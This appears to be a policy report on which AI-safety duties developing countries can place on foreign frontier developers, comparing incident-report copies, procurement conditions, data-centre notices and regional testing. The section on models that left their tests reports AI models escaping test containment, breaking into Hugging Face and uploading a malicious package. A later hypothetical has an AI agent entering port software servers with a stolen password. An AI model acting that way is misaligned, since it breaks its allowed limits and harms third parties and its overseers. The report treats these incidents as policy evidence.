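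A national law regulating AI models could change the outcome more in a country that hosts AI data centres than anywhere else in the developing world. Developers need the host's land, electricity and permits, so its government can make demands before construction starts. It could require developers to protect stored weights against theft or give notice of very large training runs, neither of which a use-based law would cover. The developer could threaten to build in a neighbouring country instead, but that threat is strong only before construction and weakens once the building is full of chips. The US government can also attach security conditions to chip exports, so the host may not be the only one setting terms.

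### Models that left their tests

A national law can rarely prevent harm that begins in another country, such as an epidemic or a cyberattack that spreads through shared software, but it might bring an earlier warning. The incidents that developers disclosed between July and September 2026 are a fair test of whether it would.

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI had traced its source, according to *When artificial intelligence models begin to 'steal', Africa must pause and think*, an opinion article in the Tanzanian newspaper The Citizen. On 26 August, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

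Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own between 30 July and 9 September. In its September assessment, the company said it had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers in any country could have downloaded it. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed break-ins by their models during tests.

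A ministry in Dar es Salaam learned of these incidents when the public did, from company reports and the press. EU officials in Brussels had little advantage over it, since they learned of the OpenAI case from a blog post. Under any reporting duty, the ministry still could not have learned about the Hugging Face intrusion before OpenAI itself knew the source.

The model duties in developing countries' laws and bills would probably not have covered the tests anyway. Vietnam's incident duty is a poor fit for a test in California of a model that nobody sells in Vietnam, and the testing exemption in Brazil's bill may well cover tests that the developers meant to contain. If one of the models had broken into a Tanzanian bank, ordinary cybersecurity law would have been more useful than these duties, but only if the bank had noticed the break-in.

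The Citizen's article argues that by relying on models built and tested elsewhere, Africa imports undisclosed vulnerabilities that others discover on their own terms. This fairly describes the cases, which also suggest that the first problem was that the developers did not know what their models were doing.

### The cryptography warning

The second disclosure put developing countries at a clearer disadvantage. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models "in recent months", their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have not published their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, and their statement doesn't name the algorithms.

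Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain heard about the discovery from the United States through classified channels. The public first heard of it on 2 December, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the newly found weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards.

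A government with no classified channel to the United States therefore probably learned of the problem on 2 December, possibly months after the US government did. Such a government still doesn't know which algorithms to replace first. The United States may have secretly briefed some developing countries. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory on preparing for quantum computing on 4 December, but Makhana Mornings' *CERT-In* (2026) mentions no link to the AI findings, and the timing could be a coincidence.

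The delay may have done little damage. The US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that he did not expect criminals to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". That is less reassuring for a government that a better-equipped intelligence service might spy on. Whitehouse also said that about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get it without doing anything. Many people in developing countries use the same services, so they will benefit too. Older phones and locally built government systems will probably take longer to get it.

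There is a good argument for telling few governments. If a developer gave the details to 100 governments, and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

But a government doesn't need to know how the attack works to start replacing old cryptography. The public warning of 2 December gave no method, and the US could in principle have sent a similar one to other governments earlier. However, rival researchers can learn from even a vague warning that there is something to find, and the companies point out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

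By contrast, Anthropic openly published its earlier findings in July 2026. They were improved attacks on a digital signature scheme called HAWK and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Developing countries thus received the details of these attacks, but very few details of the findings that posed an immediate danger.

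The usual kind of national duty on models would probably not have changed this, because the models were unreleased, the tests took place abroad and no incident had occurred. Even if Kenya had required companies to report any discovery that could harm Kenyans, the US government could have asked them not to, and few companies would have sided with Kenya.

The US government may also get more such head starts. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a June executive order that asks developers to let US agencies test their models for 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and no developing country has comparable access.

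Domestic preparation would have made more difference than a duty on model developers. India has no such duties, but CERT-In's *Advisories* include guidance on defending against AI-assisted attacks and on keeping inventories of the cryptography in software. An organisation with such an inventory can replace a broken algorithm as soon as it learns which one is broken, regardless of who found the weakness.

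### The five routes compared

| Route to harm | Would national model duties change the outcome? | Does a use-based law help? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability from training abroad | Rarely; a large market or a group might have some influence | Almost not at all | Strong that such capabilities arise; almost none that one more law would prevent them |
| Misuse through a hosted service | Sometimes, by requiring local safeguards and monitoring | Little | Serious warnings, but mostly forecasts |
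| Misuse of an open-weight model | Hardly, once the weights are public | Little | Strong that users can remove safeguards; weak on how often attackers do |
| Agents failing in essential systems | Partly, through information and reports of shared flaws | Yes, if it covers the sector and someone enforces it | Good on thin oversight; no catastrophe so far in the work cited here |
| Training or hosting moved to a lax country | Yes, in the host country | No | Good that training can move; none that safety rules have caused it |
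| Harm that begins elsewhere | Seldom prevents it; might bring a warning, but not as drafted | Little, except by making essential services sturdier | Two well-documented disclosures in 2026 |

Misuse has two rows because the answer depends heavily on whether the developer still controls the model. In most of the other rows, the country's own preparations matter more than its power over the developer. Leicht takes a similar view.

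### Should these countries regulate deployment instead?

Leicht accepts that laws like the EU Act formally regulate only access to a market. But if a market is vital and a developer can't afford to build a separate product for it, the law in effect regulates how the developer builds its models. He thinks such laws worked best when mid-level officials wrote them and few politicians paid attention, which is no longer the case with AI. He concedes that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is an effective tool, but doubts that the EU could enforce it once it became truly burdensome, because a developer could ask the US government for help.

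If that is true of the EU, it is even more true of Peru or Kenya. Leicht adds that trying uses up influence that could serve a country's own interests, and makes American politicians more hostile to safety rules in general. He argues that a government that can't regulate the models would do better to invest in defences against their misuse. A Hoover Institution paper similarly treats rules on domestic use as workable and the development of more capable AI as a separate problem.

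Leicht assumes that a state can follow his advice. Oladimeji, in a comment on an online forum, objects that Leicht is writing about places like Canada, the EU and the UK, which have working institutions and technical capacity. Many developing countries have neither binding rules on deployment nor an independent body to enforce them, so following his advice would not be easy for them. It is probably still the better use of their resources, because their regulators can at least reach local banks and clinics.

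Leicht's argument is also weaker against duties to inform than against duties to change a model. He doubts that the EU's transparency rules add much to California's. But a Vietnamese ministry can't see the confidential reports that developers send to California, so it could learn something new if local law required developers to report to it. Sending a copy of an existing report takes little effort, and a developer is unlikely to start a trade dispute over it. The benefit would also be modest, because the ministry would mostly learn about products already on sale, not about tests like those of 2026.

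Okolo and Raji ask the more basic question of why these countries have so little influence. They argue that companies from a few countries set the standards that everyone else has to use, and that the resulting dependence keeps other countries out of the negotiations where governments write the rules. Schwab and colleagues give the example of the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, which eleven states outside the Council helped negotiate. Five were Latin American, the rest were rich, and none were African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the relevant committee only in 2025, after the text was final. If governments took Leicht's advice as a reason to stop seeking influence over frontier AI, they could make that exclusion permanent.

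Leicht acknowledges the unfairness in an interview, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, where he says that by default most countries without frontier models will bear all the risk and get very little of the benefit. He disagrees with Okolo and Raji mainly about the remedy. They put more hope in regional strategies and shared institutions, while he wants each country to pursue its own interests first.

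More influence for developing countries would not necessarily mean more attention to catastrophic risk. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji describe it, groups risks into environmental harm, system-level problems such as bias, structural effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values. Engineered pathogens and loss of control are not among these headings. Orembo objects in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026) to the assumption that countries already agree on what safety is. An African government with real influence over frontier models might, with good reason, use it to address jobs, water or language.

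Leicht writes that a country might again influence how companies build frontier AI if it became strong enough. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo, 2026) describes the United States and China competing for influence in Africa, which may give some governments there room to bargain. The United Arab Emirates, India and Malaysia have more bargaining power, because developers need their land and electricity for data centres and cannot easily move the data centres once they are built.

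## What could a country without frontier developers usefully require?

The most useful requirement would probably be for frontier developers to send the country copies of the incident reports they already file abroad. This would cost little, and few developers would leave a market over it. Safety conditions in government contracts would also cost little, and a state can enforce them without going to a foreign court. Bans on dangerous capabilities, though stricter as written, depend on tests that few of these countries can run.

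| Measure | Who has the duty | Cost to the state | Enforcement against a foreign company | Does any country do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of foreign incident reports | Frontier developers that sell in the country | A few officials in an existing agency | Fines on local revenue; loss of state contracts | No known case; Vietnam requires its own reports |
| Safety conditions in procurement | Companies that sell AI to the state | Staff to read the evidence; perhaps fewer bids | Refuse or end the contract | Japan |
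| Local representative | Foreign developers above a size limit | Very little | Fines, or blocking as a last resort | The EU; Vietnam for high-risk systems |
| Acceptance of foreign evaluations | Frontier developers that sell in the country | A few specialists | Make sales depend on the documents | No known case |
| Bans by capability | Anyone who offers the model | High, unless another regulator does the testing | Suspend or block the service | The EU, in part |
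| Controls on large data centres | Operators and their largest customers | Inspectors for a few sites | Permits and electricity supply | Several hosts have signed a security declaration |
| Shared regional testing | Nobody at first | A share of one laboratory | Members' own laws and contracts | Joint tests have included Singapore and Kenya |

### Copies of incident reports

A reporting duty can easily have no effect in practice. Schwab and colleagues break such a duty into four parts: someone to report to, an event that triggers the duty, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Only three provisions in their dataset include both a deadline and a consequence. Kenya's government promised a reporting channel in its national strategy but has not yet set it up.

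A mid-sized developing country could fit all four parts into a short clause:

1. This clause applies to any company that trained a general-purpose AI model and earns money from it in this country, directly or through other firms.
2. When the company reports a serious incident involving any of its models to a foreign authority, it must send a copy to the National Cybersecurity Centre within 24 hours.
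3. If an incident has harmed people or essential services in this country, or is likely to, the company must tell the Centre within 72 hours of learning this, even if no other country requires a report.
4. The company may leave out trade secrets and details that would help someone repeat the harm. If foreign law forbids it to send a report, it must say that it is withholding one, unless the law forbids that too.
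5. The Centre must keep reports confidential but may warn anyone at risk.
6. If the company fails to report, the Centre may fine it up to 5% of its annual revenue in this country. Public bodies may not sign or renew contracts with it until it complies.

The words "any of its models" include models that the company has not released, which most of the duties discussed so far would miss.

Suppose the California company from the earlier examples earns $30 million a year in this country. A shipping firm in Rotterdam uses an AI agent built on the company's model to book cargo space. On Monday 1 March 2027, the company discovers that the agent has used a stolen password to enter the servers of a firm whose software runs the country's main port.

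If EU rules give the company five days to report this kind of incident, it might write to the AI Office on Saturday 6 March. The Centre would then get its copy by Sunday. The third paragraph of the clause could require an earlier warning, but only if the company knew the port was at risk. A model developer probably doesn't know who the software firm's customers are.

On Monday the Centre calls the port authority, whose technicians find and close an account the agent created, then change the passwords. Nobody at the Centre has to evaluate a model or work out why the agent misbehaved. The software firm might have warned its customers sooner, in which case the copy would add only that the intruder was an AI agent and that similar agents might try the same thing.

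If the company sent nothing, it could be fined at most $1.5 million. That is less than 0.01% of turnover for a company with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, so the ban on public contracts may be the stronger threat. The Centre would also have to find out that a report existed. It could ask the AI Office, but the Office might not answer.

Schwab and colleagues describe Iradukunda's proposal for a country to rely on the EU's stronger enforcement powers. The country would keep a database of serious incidents, sorted by the harm categories in the EU's Code of Practice, and share it with the EU's AI Office, which could use its powers against the developer. Iradukunda warns that in such arrangements the partner with more resources tends to set the agenda.

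The clause does not cover a developer that publishes a model's weights but earns nothing from the model in the country. It would not have produced a warning about the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026, because finding them was not an incident. It also relies on developers to notice and report what their models do, and in the Hugging Face case there may have been no early report to copy.

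Reading the reports should take little of a regulator's time away from more immediate harms, such as fraud or abusive lending apps. The AI Incident Database lists about seven incidents a week worldwide for 2025, and many of them would not meet a legal definition of a serious incident. Developers may worry more about leaks than about the work of forwarding a report, so the clause lets them remove dangerous details.

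### Safety conditions in government contracts

A government can refuse to buy an AI system unless the supplier provides evidence that it is safe. A ministry might ask for the developer's risk assessment, a list of the languages the safeguards have been tested in, and a promise to report incidents. If the supplier breaks the promise, the ministry can withhold payment or change suppliers.

Japan issued a new version of its guideline for buying generative AI in June 2026. Schwab and colleagues classed its provisions as requirements, although they found that it creates no legally enforceable duty. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey" because they want to win its contracts. A poorer government that spends less on AI should not expect the same deference. The researchers point out that several governments would have more influence if they set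 the same conditions for buying AI.

Leicht distinguishes conditions that require evidence from conditions that favour domestic suppliers. He sees the second kind as a first step towards protectionism that would leave these countries further behind. None of the documents in the sample sets conditions that favour domestic suppliers.

A small local supplier might not be able to get confidential test results from a frontier developer, so strict conditions could leave only the largest companies bidding. Accepting the summaries that developers already publish under California's law would reduce this problem.

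Procurement rules do not apply to private banks and hospitals, but their regulators can set similar conditions. Schwab and colleagues found that financial regulators had written an unusually large share of the enforceable guidance. However, their existing reporting rules are often triggered by events such as data breaches, service outages or suspicious transactions, so an AI failure that causes none of these might not have to be reported to anyone.

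### A local representative

A regulator needs someone to send questions and fines to. The EU requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative, whereas Vietnam requires a contact point only for high-risk systems. Requiring a local contact is not new to developing countries, since India already makes large social networks employ compliance staff who live in the country.

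Requiring a local representative gives a small market the most reason to fear that developers will stay away. If a representative costs $50,000 a year, the company in the example would spend about 0.2% of its local revenue on one. In a country where it earned only $200,000, the cost would be a quarter of its revenue there. A small country could exempt companies below a certain number of users, or accept one representative for a regional group such as the East African Community.

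Governments can also abuse such a rule by threatening local staff to get posts removed or obtain users' data. A law firm that accepts official letters but is not personally liable for what the developer does would serve the safety purpose with less danger. However, the firm could not make the developer pay a fine. The government's last resort would be to block the service, which would also harm its users.

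### Accepting foreign evaluations

Small medicines regulators often rely on an assessment by a larger one, such as the European Medicines Agency, but make the final decision themselves. A country could do the same for frontier models by asking developers for the evaluations they have done for the EU instead of ordering new ones.

But nobody in the EU approves a frontier model before release, so a ministry that accepted the developer's report to the AI Office would be relying mainly on the developer's own account. A medicine also stays the same after approval, whereas developers update their models several times a year and can use different filters in different countries.

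The law would therefore have to require the developer to sign a confirmation that the local version has the same safeguards as the evaluated one. This might be the most valuable part of the rule. Developers may already sell the same version everywhere, but the confirmation would give the country something to enforce if they stopped.

Schwab and colleagues describe four ways their twenty jurisdictions handle evaluation, and accepting another country's results is not one of them. The closest case is Switzerland, which one expert said lacks rules because it relies on the reach of the EU AI Act, but that reliance does not give Swiss officials any documents.

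Foreign evaluations are most useful for dangers that are the same everywhere, such as a model's knowledge of virology. They are much less useful for judging whether a model's safeguards work in Hausa. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for comparable evaluations and for each country to become better able to test AI under local conditions, according to *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

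### Bans on what a system can do

A law could forbid anyone to offer a model that gives a layperson competent help with making a virus more dangerous, but it would be hard to find out which models do. Nearly 70% of the absolute bans in Schwab and colleagues' dataset specify no way of detecting a breach. Most of the prohibitions in the dataset concern conduct that was illegal before AI, so police and courts already know how to deal with it, but they have no such experience with bans on a model's capabilities.

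Banning a dangerous capability can also block its legitimate uses. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software can help the bank as well as a thief. A rule against offering such a model without adequate safeguards is easier to defend than a ban. The EU's new prohibition on systems that produce abusive images partly works this way.

A country that cannot test models could automatically suspend a model when a named foreign regulator restricts it for safety reasons, unless the country's own regulator decides otherwise. This would cost almost nothing, but it would have no effect until the foreign regulator acted, and it would give regulators such as the EU's considerable influence over which models people in countries like Peru or Ghana can use.

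A ban can be in place for years before the means to apply it exist. The 2023 data-protection rules of Dubai's international financial centre allow the commercial use of certain AI systems only on conditions that depend on outside certification. Schwab and colleagues report that the framework for that certification followed in 2026.

### Large data centres

A country that hosts large data centres has more power over developers, as the previous section explained, but it needs a rule that the operator can follow. An operator may not know what a customer is computing, though it does charge for the use of its chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the chip time needed to reach California's threshold is

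10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

or about 69 million chip-hours. The law could require the operator to notify the government when one customer is likely to use half that amount within six months. The government could then ask the customer what it is training and how it will protect the weights.

Running a popular chatbot could take as many chips as training a model, so the notice would only give the state a reason to ask what the chips are being used for. A developer could also stay below the limit by dividing its training between countries. Still, the state would need inspectors for only a few sites, and it could make the duty to give notice a condition of the building permit or electricity contract.

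Some host countries have accepted security commitments. India, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States and others in November 2026 (Combs 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration is meant to prevent unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology. That could help protect a model's weights from theft, but it is different from telling the host country what a developer is training.

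### Shared testing through regional bodies

Few small countries could justify their own model-testing laboratory. If one with 20 staff cost $2 million a year, ten countries could share it for $200,000 each. A regional health agency in the Caribbean already reviews medicines for small states.

The laboratory would do best to focus on what foreign evaluators neglect, such as safeguards in regional languages. It would need far less computing power than a developer, because it could test a hosted model by sending it questions and could run the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter open-weight model on a single server. The joint test that Singapore led in 2025, with Kenya among the participants, was on this scale.

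Developers would have no duty to cooperate with a regional laboratory, and one might close the accounts of testers who kept asking its model about pathogens. Member states would need the developer's agreement or a law protecting authorised testers. Member states would also have to act on bad results themselves, for example by refusing to buy the model, because a regional laboratory normally cannot issue orders.

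In November 2026, governments and experts discussed a related idea at an AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN hosted in Bridgetown. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, paid for by governments, businesses and philanthropies. The proposal was mainly about access to computing power, but a small part of such a pool would be enough for testing.

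### International agreements and networks

Few developing countries take part in the existing international arrangements on frontier AI.

| Route | Developing countries taking part | Status |
|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Kenya and Singapore | Voluntary cooperation between public bodies |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Uruguay, among other signatories | Treaty; nobody had ratified it by March 2026 |
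| Paris Call | Bahrain and Sierra Leone | Voluntary declaration |
| Global framework proposed by the UN Secretary-General | Open to all UN members | Proposal, with a target of late 2027 |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists ten members of the Network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its work is technical. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, the members have published agreed practices for automated evaluations and the questions they have not settled. Any government can read these, but Kenya, the only African member, can also help write them. Membership gives Kenya no power over developers and no right to see unreleased models.

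The Council of Europe convention would bind governments, not developers. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 countries and the EU as signatories and describes the convention as technology-neutral and concerned with democracy, the rule of law and the effects of AI. A country that joined would still have to write its own rules for model developers if it wanted any.

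The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 deals more directly with frontier models, and frontier developers have signed it. The first list of governments, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six names, and Bahrain was the only developing country among them. By the next day, the Dutch government's list, in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), had nine, including Sierra Leone. Sierra Leone's president has also demanded a greater African voice in AI governance, according to the Office of the President.

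The signatories agreed to publish the less sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. They were more cautious about incidents, recognising the value of sharing timely information, including early signs of serious harm, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Sierra Leone could cite that statement if it asked OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, all signatories, for copies of their incident reports.

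A country without frontier developers could not cite the Paris Call to Google or Meta, which did not sign it. The United States and China did not sign either, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The French AI safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked enforcement power, and it sets no common limits on risk. Small countries can still cite it before they have any law of their own.

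In Bridgetown on 23 November, Guterres made the broadest proposal. He asked UN members to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) says the framework could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must extend to the companies that build these systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

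Every country would have a voice in this process, unlike in the other three. Political interest has also grown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017. But allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres leaves office at the end of December. His successor will have to keep the governments to his timetable. Leicht also doubts that any international agreement can bind the US government.

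### Acting before there is an agreement

Schwab and colleagues argue that states need not wait for such an agreement. They think the more immediate question for countries without frontier developers is what those countries can verify, although most international debate has been about which capabilities to prohibit. A legislature could, for example, attach legal consequences to what the country's existing evaluation body finds, without limiting what a later treaty might require.

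They suggest looking for laws that are missing only one part. A prohibition might need a way to detect breaches, or an evaluation duty might need an accredited body to check the results, as in Dubai. They think clearer definitions of general-purpose AI, and of the capabilities a ban would cover, would do more to align countries' rules than any single new law. They present these as their own judgements and do not recommend a particular law to any country.

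The argument is strongest for countries that can build on measures they have already adopted or proposed. India and Singapore publish methods for testing AI and could require government suppliers to use them. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner with enforcement powers, who could run the reporting channel promised in the national strategy. South Africa would have to start from scratch, since the researchers found no relevant provision there.

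Schwab and colleagues' data do not record evaluation bodies' staff, budgets or skills, so they do not establish the paper's view that these bodies lack a mandate more than technical skill. Giving a testing body with two employees the power to suspend a model would add little. A country in that position would do better to start with duties that don't require it to do its own testing, such as forwarding incident reports.
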